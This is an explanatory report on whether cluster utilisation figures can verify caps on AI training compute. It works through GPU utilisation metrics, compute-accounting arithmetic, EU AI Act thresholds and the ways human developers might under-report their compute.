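# Can reported cluster utilisation verify a cap on AI compute?

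## What compute caps limit and what clusters report

A compute cap is a limit on the computing power that an AI developer may hold, rent or use. Developers train large AI models on clusters, which are groups of linked servers that can contain many thousands of specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. More chips running for longer tend to produce a more capable model, and only a few companies can make the chips, so many proposals for slowing or supervising AI development start with the hardware. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions or multiplications that make up almost all of a training run. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and an H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

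Usage reports are one way to check a cap on compute. Cluster operators already record how busy their chips are, for scheduling and billing, so a report drawn from those records costs far less than a team of inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five included usage reporting and seven included a registry of chip locations. Existing rules also rely on self-reporting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it covers, including the US and the UK, has an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers declare.

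### Three things a cap can limit

A hardware cap limits the chips that a developer holds or that manufacturers supply. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) for each developer or researcher, enough for five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. Some treaty proposals set much higher caps. Koopmanschap and Barten list $10^{19}$ FLOP/s (roughly 10,000 H100s) for *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and co-authors, and $10^{20}$ FLOP/s (roughly 100,000 H100s) for Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

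Two newer proposals would limit production instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario published by Larsen and co-authors in 2026, in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, proposes halting production of chips capable of training while letting factories keep making chips that can only run approved models. US export controls, including the rule of November 2026, also apply to chips.

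A training-run cap limits the operations that go into one model. The strictest worked-out example is the draft US–China treaty in Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the research institute that drafted the treaty, gives the numbers:

- Training above $10^{22}$ FLOP requires monitoring.
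- The treaty bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$.
- It bans any training at all above $10^{24}$.

By 2025 about 30 models had already passed $10^{25}$, so the ban would sit at less than a tenth of what each of them used. Miotti and Aguirre both put the ban at $10^{27}$. (The EU's AI Act has a training-compute threshold as well, but crossing it brings extra duties and no ban.)

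Proposals often pair a cap on hardware with a cap on training runs. Hardware at Aguirre's speed limit would take about 116 days at full peak to reach his limit on one run. Under Miotti's numbers it would take more than three years, so there the speed limit constrains training more than the run limit does. MIRI's treaty also requires states to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. At full peak, 16 H100s perform just under $10^{22}$ operations in a week, and monitoring of training begins at $10^{22}$.

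A period cap limits total operations over a stretch of time, whatever they are for. Barnett's example is $10^{21}$ FLOP a month, with a budget that renews monthly or after an audit. One H100 at full peak would use that up in under twelve days, so to run for a whole 30-day month it would have to average less than 39% of its peak. Utilisation therefore directly determines compliance with a period cap, but not with a hardware cap. The five H100s that Barnett's hardware cap permits would count towards it even if nobody switched them on, although at full peak they could perform about thirteen times the monthly budget in a month.

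Some recent proposals are not compute caps in any of these senses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. This would restrict how companies use their chips, but not how many they have. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 sets thresholds on capability, measured partly by how accurately a model predicts text. The 70% rule still raises a problem that recurs throughout this subject, because a percentage of a cluster's compute can be calculated with several different denominators.

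### From installed chips to useful work

A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, has an installed capacity of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s whether or not the GPUs are running. This figure depends on which peak is used. Vendors often advertise a "sparse" peak, which assumes that half the values in certain calculations are zero and can be skipped. It is about double the ordinary "dense" peak.

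Available capacity excludes chips that are broken or down for maintenance. Software called the scheduler assigns some of the available chips to jobs, and these make up allocated capacity. An allocated chip may be doing very little. According to HPE's *Historical Cluster Usage Data*, the manual for a commercial training platform, if a user holds one GPU for an hour and uses 20% of it, the usage report still counts the full hour.

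An operator needs counters on the chip to measure how a GPU is used during the hours it is allocated. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* defines the reading that monitoring tools usually call "GPU utilization" as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (routines running on the GPU) were executing. This is a crude measure, because a single small routine that never stops can push it to 100%. SM utilisation is a finer measure, based on the GPU's many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are its main processing blocks. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines SM activity as the fraction of time in which each SM had at least one warp (a bundle of threads) active, averaged over all SMs. A warp that is waiting for data from memory counts as active, so NVIDIA calls a value of 0.8 necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

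Tensor activity is a closer measure of arithmetic. It is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were working, and matrix multiplication makes up most of a training run. It is an average, so 20% could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors were working all the time or that all of them were working a fifth of the time. It also counts cycles rather than operations. In NVIDIA's sample run on an A100, tensor activity settles near 93%, while the test load achieves about 253 TFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's dense peak of 312. Much of the gap is probably because a chip running below its rated clock speed completes fewer cycles each second.

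The last two figures in the chain count operations. For $N$ chips with a peak of $P$ FLOP/s each, hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) and model FLOP utilisation (MFU) are

$$\text{HFU}=\frac{\text{operations executed per second}}{N\times P}\qquad \text{MFU}=\frac{\text{operations the model requires per second}}{N\times P}$$

In training, developers usually calculate the numerator of MFU by multiplying the tokens processed per second (a token is a word or part of a word) by the operations the model requires for each token. HFU can be higher than MFU because software can repeat operations to save memory. Training sends data forward through the model and then works backward to adjust it, and the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass. Software can store those values or discard them and compute them again. HFU counts the repeated operations, but MFU leaves them out because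 they don't advance the training. The forward pass is about a third of the required work, so repeating all of it makes HFU about four-thirds of MFU.

For the invented cluster, the whole chain over one month might look like this, with the last four rows averaged over the 760 allocated GPUs:

| Figure | How it arises | Equivalent in fully used GPUs | Share of installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | all chips present | 1,000 | 100% |
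| Available | 50 down or in maintenance | 950 | 95% |
| Allocated | 80% of available | 760 | 76% |
| SM-busy | SM utilisation of 75% | 570 | 57% |
| Tensor-unit-busy | tensor activity of 50% | 380 | 38% |
| Operations executed | HFU of 40% | 304 | 30.4% |
| Operations the model needed | MFU of 30% | 228 | 22.8% |

An operator could truthfully report very different "utilisation" figures for the same cluster, depending on the measure used. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts GPU servers engaged in training at 80% operational time on average, with well-optimised models reaching 35% to 45% of the chips' performance while the servers run. Counting the time when the servers are not running lowers the 35% to 45% range to 28% to 36%.

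### One university's dashboard

The University of Chicago publishes usage figures for one of its research clusters, which show how much an ordinary operator can measure. Its *Utilization* dashboard reports that jobs used 77.7% of available GPU-hours and 73.5% of installed GPU-hours in the year to date. The second figure is lower because only 94.6% of installed GPU-hours were available (0.777 × 0.946 = 0.735). Jobs received 810,100 GPU-hours, which implies that about 1.1 million were installed, of which roughly 60,000 were unavailable and 230,000 were idle. The dashboard marks the freshness of its data as unknown, so these figures may not be current.

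Both percentages are allocation ratios. University of Chicago's *Methodology* explains that the widely used scheduler Slurm records that a job held a GPU, but not whether the GPU was busy. A job that holds eight H100s and uses one looks the same in Slurm's records as a job that keeps all eight fully busy. The software that would collect chip counters is not yet running on the cluster, so the bottom half of the table above would be blank for Chicago.

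Slurm's accounting there also omits which GPU model served each hour. This hardly matters to a university checking for idle machines, but it matters a good deal for a compute cap because an H100's peak operations per hour are about three times an A100's.

### Who produces each figure, and who could change it

Chicago's staff publish utilisation with both denominators because they consider it the number "most easily massaged", and they also publish their collector's source code. They are guarding against the temptation to make a cluster look busier than it was. A developer under a compute cap has a motive to make its cluster look smaller or idler instead, and publishing the lower percentage does not prevent that.

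The installed and allocated figures come from the scheduler and from files the operator maintains. At Chicago, staff keep a configuration file of when each group of GPUs entered service, and the dashboard uses it for days when Slurm's capacity report is missing. The file doesn't record downtime, so on those days every installed chip counts as available. A GPU missing from both Slurm and the file would not appear in any figure. Outsiders can redo the sums from the published daily totals, but the raw job records stay on the cluster. The collector never requests job names, because they often contain unpublished paper titles or identifiers of research subjects. This is sensible privacy practice, but it also removes much of what an inspector would want to see.

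Billing records can be better evidence, at least where the developer rents its chips, because the provider keeps them and the developer cannot edit them alone. A developer that owns its cluster has no such provider. Even when everyone is honest, billing records may not match the usage report. HPE warns that the totals in its report may fall below the cloud provider's because they leave out idle time. Users of HPE's platform can also change an experiment's labels after it has run, and the next nightly aggregation copies the new labels into the usage data. This makes the labels less reliable for telling training from other work.

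Chip counters are more objective in one respect, because the hardware does the counting, but the operator still controls how the readings are collected. NVIDIA's software needs administrator rights to read the counters, and one command pauses the readings for every GPU under the same monitoring process, leaving blanks in the record. An operator may do this for an innocent reason, since NVIDIA's debugging tools need the same counters and its manual recommends a pause while they run. A gap in the log is therefore weak evidence of anything. NVIDIA also supplies a program that generates artificial load for testing the counters, so a high reading does not prove that the chip was doing useful work.

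The training software calculates MFU, and the developer writes or configures that software. The developer also supplies the token count, the operations per token and the peak speed used as the denominator. Using the chips' sparse peak instead of their dense peak halves the reported MFU, even though the chips run exactly as before. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cautions that software monitoring may be easier to subvert than other methods. It rates the technological readiness of software monitoring as low and that of data-centre-level controls as high.

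### Accuracy and compliance are separate questions

Even if reported utilisation figures are exact and nobody has tampered with them, whether they can verify compliance depends on the type of cap. They can't verify compliance with a hardware cap, because it counts idle chips the same as busy ones.

The answer is less clear under a training-run cap. At full peak, the invented cluster could perform $2.6\times10^{24}$ operations in 30 days, well over the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban. At the 22.8% of installed capacity in the table, the models it trained needed about $5.9\times10^{23}$, which is under the threshold. An accurate figure would therefore show that the cluster complied in that month taken alone. A second month like it would bring the sum to $1.2\times10^{24}$, and compliance would then depend on whether both months went into one model or forty, which cannot be determined from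 a utilisation percentage. It also depends on which operations the cap counts, since the cluster executes a third more operations than the models need.

A period cap is the easiest kind to verify from reported usage, because an exact count of operations on every chip the developer controls would show whether it had complied. The difficulty is confirming that the count covers every chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Calculating the unexplained chip-hours requires knowing the installed capacity, which a usage report cannot establish by itself. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, if undeclared chips exist elsewhere, the verifier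 is monitoring only the compute that its owner chose to show.

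## How a usage report becomes a compute total

A usage report gives a percentage, while a cap on a training run or on a month's work is a number of operations. Four quantities connect the two:

$$C = N\times H\times L\times U$$

A usage report can be converted into a compute total with the formula $C = N \times H \times L \times U$, where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips, $H$ the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, $L$ the time in seconds, and $U$ the average utilisation over that time. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula to developers who have to estimate a model's training compute under the EU's AI Act.

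Suppose a developer trains one model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days, under a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP per training run. An H100's dense peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 TFLOP/s, and 30 days is 2.592 million seconds. At 100% utilisation the cluster would perform

$$10{,}000\times(989\times10^{12})\times(2.592\times10^{6})\approx2.56\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

At 35% utilisation the total is $9.0\times10^{24}$, which complies. At 45% it is $1.15\times10^{25}$, which is a breach. The line falls at 39%.

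Both 35% and 45% are ordinary MFU figures for training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. A developer that reached 45% and reported 35% would therefore not look suspicious. Each percentage point here corresponds to about $2.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, more than twice the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty.

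The formula multiplies its factors, so a 10% error in any one of them produces a 10% error in the total. Leaving 1,000 of the 10,000 chips out of $N$ lowers the total by 10%, and so does reporting 40.5% utilisation instead of 45%.

The running time and the utilisation figure also have to cover the same hours. If the cluster ran at 45% for 23 days and stood idle for seven, its average for the month was 34.5%. Using 23 days with 45%, or 30 days with 34.5%, gives $8.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Using 23 days with 34.5% deducts the idle week twice and gives $6.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP. This mistake is easy to make when a report gives a running time and a percentage but not the hours over which the percentage was averaged.

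### The peak depends on the number format

Chips can store and multiply numbers in formats of different lengths, and shorter numbers are faster to process. Erben and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the length doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Applied to the 10,000 H100s, with utilisation held at 35%, the rule gives very different totals:

| Number format | Peak per chip (TFLOP/s) | 30-day ceiling (FLOP) | Utilisation that reaches $10^{25}$ | Total at 35% (FLOP) |
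|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 495 | $1.28\times10^{25}$ | 78% | $4.5\times10^{24}$ |
| 16-bit | 989 | $2.56\times10^{25}$ | 39% | $9.0\times10^{24}$ |
| 8-bit | about 1,980 | $5.13\times10^{25}$ | 19.5% | $1.8\times10^{25}$ |

(A real developer would probably reach a lower percentage in 8-bit than in 16-bit, because the chip's memory and network don't speed up along with its arithmetic.)

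The Commission counts all operations equally, though a compute cap could give less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also recommends equal counting in its *Issue Brief*. The justification is that the number of operations matters far more to a model's abilities than their precision. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations. Under equal counting, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can use up its allowance about twice as fast on the same chips.

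A report can therefore mislead without containing a false number. If the developer trained in 8-bit and reached 35% of the 8-bit peak, the run took $1.8\times10^{25}$ operations. A verifier who sees only "35%" and multiplies by the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s will get $9.0\times10^{24}$ and approve the run.

Many training runs mix formats, and a GPU may run two programs at once, such as 16-bit training and 8-bit inference (running a finished model for users). Erben and colleagues say operators can't measure utilisation separately for each program on a shared GPU. They advise using the peak of the shortest format in such cases, which may overstate the total.

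Erben and colleagues are less convincing on BitNet models, an unusual design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations. They suggest cutting the compute estimate for such a model to about a thirty-eighth of the usual one. But they get that ratio from the energy each operation consumes, so it measures energy saved rather than operations avoided. The reduction also conflicts with their own advice to count every operation equally.

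### When the ceiling is enough

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a cluster can't have performed more operations than its number of chips × peak speed per chip × time. If that maximum is below the cap, the developer complied, whatever its utilisation was.

At the 16-bit peak, up to 3,900 H100s running for 30 days, or 320 running for a year, would stay within a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP whatever their utilisation. Either case comes to about 2.8 million chip-hours. A language model in one of the European Commission's worked examples took 370,000 H100-hours to train. That is at most $1.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so no utilisation figure is needed to place the model below the cap.

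The argument fails if the chip count is incomplete, so it depends on inspections, registries or some other check on the number of chips. The calculation must also use the peak throughput for the fastest number format the developer could have used. A verifier who can't rule out 8-bit training has to halve the limit to about 1,950 H100s for 30 days. For a cap on training runs, the period must cover the whole run, including earlier training of any model the developer started from.

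A verifier could raise the 30-day limit from 3,900 H100s to 6,500 by assuming that no training run exceeds 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range. The lower limit follows from arithmetic, but the higher one also depends on this guess about engineering, which may be wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of below 1% to around 90% for utilisation across all AI workloads.

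The verdict depends on the usage report only when the ceiling is above the cap, meaning the developer has enough hardware to break the cap. In those cases, the developer also has the most to gain from understating its utilisation.

### What a low average leaves open

If the total for a month is below the cap, as it is at 35% on the 10,000 chips, an accurate average is enough to show that the developer complied that month. Over a longer period the total will usually exceed the cap, and the average can't show how much of it each job used. For example, if the same cluster averages 15% over a year, it performs $4.7\times10^{25}$ operations. The annual report would give the same 15% whether the cluster did a hundred runs of $4.7\times10^{23}$ operations, each below 5% of the cap, or trained one model at 45% for four months, using almost five times the cap, and then stood idle for eight.

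Adding labels to the report helps only if someone checks them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training while its entire data centre works on one training run. For the 10,000 chips at 45% utilisation, the false label would reduce the apparent training total from $1.15\times10^{25}$ to $2.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, even though the overall utilisation figure would be correct.

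Undeclared chips don't affect the reported average. If the developer truthfully reports 35% for its 10,000 H100s and runs another 2,000 elsewhere at 45%, the undeclared chips add $2.3\times10^{24}$ operations. If both sites worked on the same model, the run used a total of $1.13\times10^{25}$ operations and exceeded the cap.

### Compute accounting

Inside a known data centre, compute accounting can narrow down what the chips were doing, because the verifier checks the declared work and sees how many chip-hours remain unexplained. It might work as follows for the 10,000 H100s, with invented workloads:

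1. The verifier counts chip-hours. If all 10,000 chips are on for 720 hours, that makes 7.2 million. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring this with electricity meters on the power supply to each server, backed by cameras and seals that show tampering.
2. The operator declares its workloads: one training run that required $5.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP and inference that required $3.0\times10^{24}$.
3. The verifier checks the declarations, for instance by repeating small samples of the work and comparing results.
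4. The verifier converts the checked work into chip-hours. An H100 at full peak performs $3.56\times10^{18}$ operations an hour. Assuming an MFU of 45%, the training run accounts for 3.12 million chip-hours. Assuming 30%, the inference accounts for 2.81 million.
5. The verifier subtracts these from the total. About 1.27 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for at most $4.5\times10^{24}$ operations at full peak.

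The remainder is less than half the cap, so the developer can't have fitted a separate illegal run into that month. But it could have secretly used the unexplained hours to extend the declared run, so the verifier should also add the remainder to the declared run's compute. The sum is $9.5\times10^{24}$, still just under the cap.

A remainder of this size is acceptable for one month but too large if it recurs every month of a training run. Erben and colleagues note that large training runs usually take two to four months, and four such remainders would allow $1.8\times10^{25}$ operations. A lower cap is also harder to verify. MIRI's proposed ban begins at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and to rule out a hidden run of that size in a single month, the operator would have to explain about 96% of its chip-hours.

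Checking the declarations can take little compute, at least for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) calculates the compute needed to repeat 50 randomly chosen batches, each with 64 sequences of text averaging 6,000 tokens. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, this takes about $3.8\times10^{18}$ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a day's work on the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Spread over the day, the check needs about 44 TFLOP/s, a small part of one H100's peak. With ten times as many batches and much longer texts, the check's share of the day's work rises to about 0.16%.

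Repeating part of a training run requires more from the operator. Scher and Thiergart say it needs copies of the model saved during training, the data, the settings and the random seed. Developers consider much of this secret, so the run has to be repeated in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the method would take one to five years to develop.

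The conversion in step 4 has a weakness because the verifier has to assume a utilisation figure. If the figure is too low, the verifier credits the declared work with more chip-hours than it took, and the developer can use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high MFU, although this makes honest but inefficient developers look bad. In the example, a developer that really trained at 35% needed 4.01 million chip-hours for the run but gets credit for only 3.12 million. The other 890,000 chip-hours make up most of the unexplained remainder.

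Baker and colleagues suggest giving developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Between rival states, this would mean transferring technology, though Baker and colleagues argue that the gains are limited because training runs already commonly reach about 50% efficiency.

A verifier could also estimate operations from power use, without assuming an MFU. But the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy varies with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. A power reading may therefore fit several totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. A third approach treats chip-hours as accounted for when their pattern of power use or data traffic matches that of a checked workload. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a developer could compress a workload into fewer hours while keeping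 its pattern.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence, a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data centre. The verifier would record the fingerprint, and the operator would later have to show that its declared workloads match that traffic.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

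### Recomputation and the declared total

Even a truthful declaration may not match the number of operations the chips performed. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but its chips performed $1.5\times10^{25}$ because they repeated calculations to save memory. A verifier who has only a count of operations can't tell whether the extra $0.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP was recomputation or hidden work.

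The usual estimate of training compute leaves out recomputation. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens (here $N$ no longer means chips), the forward pass takes about $2ND$ operations and the backward pass about $4ND$, for a total of $6ND$. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) describes chips repeating a forward pass to save memory, but developers still declare $6ND$ when this happens. One full repetition raises the executed total to $8ND$, which is the four-thirds ratio of HFU to MFU mentioned earlier. A run declared at $10^{25}$ operations would then take $1.33\times10^{25}$. Scher and Thiergart's $1.5\times10^{25}$ would require more than one full extra forward pass, so it is better read as a round illustration than as a typical case.

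The gap between executed and required operations can determine whether a developer complied. If the 10,000 H100s ran at an HFU of 45% and repeated every forward pass, they executed $1.15\times10^{25}$ operations, but the model required only $8.7\times10^{24}$ (an MFU of about 34%). The run would therefore exceed a cap of $10^{25}$ operations if the cap counted executed operations, but not if it counted only required ones.

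Both the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude recomputation. The Forum argues that the repeated operations save memory without making the model more capable. This is reasonable for a rule that uses compute to identify capable models, but less helpful for compute accounting, because the verifier still has to explain what the chips were doing during the extra operations. If a developer may attribute a third more operations to recomputation without proof, it can use up to $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations for other purposes for every $10^{25}$ it declares.

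Baker and colleagues propose fixing a maximum ratio of HFU to MFU in advance. At the strictest ratio of 1, any recomputation would count as unexplained work, and developers would have to avoid it at a substantial cost in efficiency. A looser ratio would reduce that cost but leave more room for hidden work. The problem mostly concerns training, since inference doesn't normally involve recomputation. (Work repeated after a hardware failure creates a similar gap.)

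Some checks don't depend on the ratio. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data between small groups of chips so that the groups can't train a large model together. This limit would work no matter how many redundant operations the chips performed.

### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to, and must supply its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

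The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate compute by multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the formula above, or by working from the model's design. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the second method is the $6ND$ estimate. Developers may use another method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions.

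Only some of a developer's computing counts towards the total. This includes compute used to generate training data with another model, unless the data is public, and it covers generated examples that the developer discarded. Failed experiments, safety tests and recomputation don't count. A hardware log of the final training run may therefore omit some compute that counts, and a log of the whole cluster will probably include much that doesn't.

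The European Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't say which measure it means. Since recomputation is excluded, MFU is the only common measure that fits. In the invented 1,000-GPU cluster described earlier, SM utilisation was 75% and MFU was 30%, so using SM utilisation would inflate the compute total by a factor of 2.5.

The Commission assumes the utilisation figure in the guidelines' worked examples. For the model that took 370,000 H100-hours, it assumes 50% and gets $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP. With the usual range of 20% to 60%, the total could be anywhere from $2.6\times10^{23}$ to $7.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. This uncertainty makes no difference for a model so far below the $10^{25}$ threshold, but it would for a model near it.

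The 30% margin creates a similar problem. If the developer of the 10,000-chip run reports $9.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP, the true total could be as high as $1.17\times10^{25}$ and still be within the margin. The range of possible true totals falls entirely on one side of the threshold only if the reported total is below $7.7\times10^{24}$ or above $1.43\times10^{25}$. For this cluster, those totals correspond to utilisation of 30% and 56%. Most of the normal range for training lies between them, so an honest estimate within the permitted margin would often fail to show which side of the threshold the run was on.

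### Checking the developer's estimate

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both a hardware-based and a design-based estimate, so that the regulator can compare them. The two usually agree fairly well when the inputs are known. The simple $6ND$ formula can also be close to a more detailed calculation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, while a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives $4.06\times10^{25}$.

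With incomplete information, however, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch a developer that reported one estimate of $9\times10^{24}$ and another of $10^{26}$, but it would miss the difference between 35% and 45% utilisation, which changes the total by less than 30%.

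They also propose using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller estimate. For estimates of $8.2\times10^{24}$ and $1.2\times10^{25}$, the ordinary average is $1.01\times10^{25}$, just over the threshold, while the harmonic mean is $9.7\times10^{24}$, just under it. This seems an odd choice when the main worry is under-reporting.

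The larger difficulty is that both estimates come from the developer. A developer that understated its training tokens and its utilisation by the same proportion would produce two matching false totals. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing disclosures can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. A regulator could also roughly infer the compute from independent evidence, such as the energy used in training or the model's scores on standard tests. A model that performed unusually well for its declared compute would warrant a closer look, though better training methods could also explain the result.

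Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based estimate for regulation because it reveals less about the model's design and outsiders can check parts of it. They would let developers submit averages across the cluster, since logs for each of 100,000 GPUs would be unwieldy. However, averages remove the detail that could show which chips worked on which job.

They also recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP, because they expect too many models to pass $10^{25}$. The higher threshold would make verification easier too. The 10,000 H100s would need 117 days at peak throughput to reach it, so a reliable chip count would be enough to show that a shorter run stayed below it.

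### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, whose records are a second source for part of the calculation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a customer used and whether it was for something like large-scale training. At a minimum, they have billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Verifying finer details, such as which data went into a model, would require access to the customer's code and data.

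A bill for chip-hours gives the number of chips and the time, and the chip model gives the peak speed, which is enough to calculate the maximum possible compute. If a developer rented all its chips from one provider and the bill shows fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours, its 16-bit training stayed below $10^{25}$ FLOP. A bill for 7.2 million, as in the 10,000-chip example, can't settle whether training stayed below that level, because the total would be below it at 35% utilisation and above it at 45%.

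Erben and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's total compute. It can multiply the rented chips' peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation, or it can use records of activity such as data traffic between chips. They consider the second method more precise, but both results upper bounds on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used the chips for other work. However, the first result is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one. A provider that assumed 35% for a customer running at 45% would underestimate the total.

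The records are also not fully independent, because many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to companies that supply their own compute, so a developer could not avoid those duties on the grounds that it is not a customer. But the same company would then be both developer and record-keeper, and a regulator would have little reason to trust one set of its figures more than the other.

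Developers can also divide their use among several providers, so one provider's records may show only part of a run. A regulator would have to combine records across companies and often across borders. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the EU's legal authority to demand such records is unclear. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for records as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers support their estimates, but a developer that wanted to hide its compute use could decline to take part. The prospects are weaker still for treaties between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which includes cloud metadata among the mechanisms it assesses, finds that those ready for use today have limited value for verifying a treaty.

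## Scattered chips, reserved capacity and workload mix in scheduler records

Idle chips matter for a compute cap because a developer might be able to use them for a larger training run. But an operator can't always use them immediately. Some are in servers that don't suit the waiting jobs, and others are reserved for morning traffic. A utilisation percentage doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

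Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has released unusually detailed records of this problem. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of records from a cluster that 81 Alibaba departments share, covering about 14 million jobs and 155,410 GPUs from Nvidia and other vendors in 37,707 servers. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, so the paper is partly the company's account of its own cluster. However, the data are public, and Zhang and Liao (2026) have analysed them independently in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*.

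Zhang and Liao found that the cluster grew from 111,321 GPUs to 155,410 during the six months. A steady allocation ratio of, say, 93% would have hidden an increase of about 41,000 in allocated GPUs.

Li and colleagues sort the jobs into four main types. Online inference, which answers users' requests, made up 54.6% of the workload. Offline inference, which processes large batches of data while no user waits, made up 21.6%, training 19.5%, and development (mostly interactive coding sessions) 3.4%. Zhang and Liao counted every execution of a job once, however long it ran, and got quite different shares, with offline inference at 79.7%, online inference at 12.3% and training at 7.4%. Li and colleagues probably weighted their shares by GPU time, which gives more weight to services that run for days.

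### Four causes of fragmentation

Fragmentation occurs when idle GPUs can't serve a job because of where they are or what they lack. Whether idle capacity is usable therefore depends on the job. In *Beware of Fragmentation*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a server with 0.6 of a GPU free, which can run a job that needs half a GPU but not one that needs a whole GPU.

Such part-used GPUs were once a serious problem at Alibaba. Several small models can share a GPU, but the leftover fractions may be too small for the next job. Over one week in a cluster of 1,280 GPUs, Weng and colleagues found that 21–42% of the unallocated capacity was unusable. Another cluster, with more than 6,200 GPUs, stopped accepting jobs at 92% allocation, with the equivalent of 500 GPUs still free. This waste is negligible in the newer records because few jobs share GPUs any more. Large generative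 models fill most of a GPU's memory by themselves, and jobs that share a GPU can slow each other down.

A more common cause now is stranded GPUs, which are whole GPUs left over on partly filled servers. If a job takes two GPUs on an eight-GPU server, the other six can't serve a job that needs all eight. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes three servers with three, five and two GPUs free. Ten GPUs are free in total, but a job in two parts, each needing four GPUs on one server, can't start because only one server has at least four free.

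The third cause is a shortage of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that fetch and prepare data for the GPUs. A server can have idle GPUs while all its CPU cores are reserved. The fourth cause is network layout, which affects jobs that spread over many servers.

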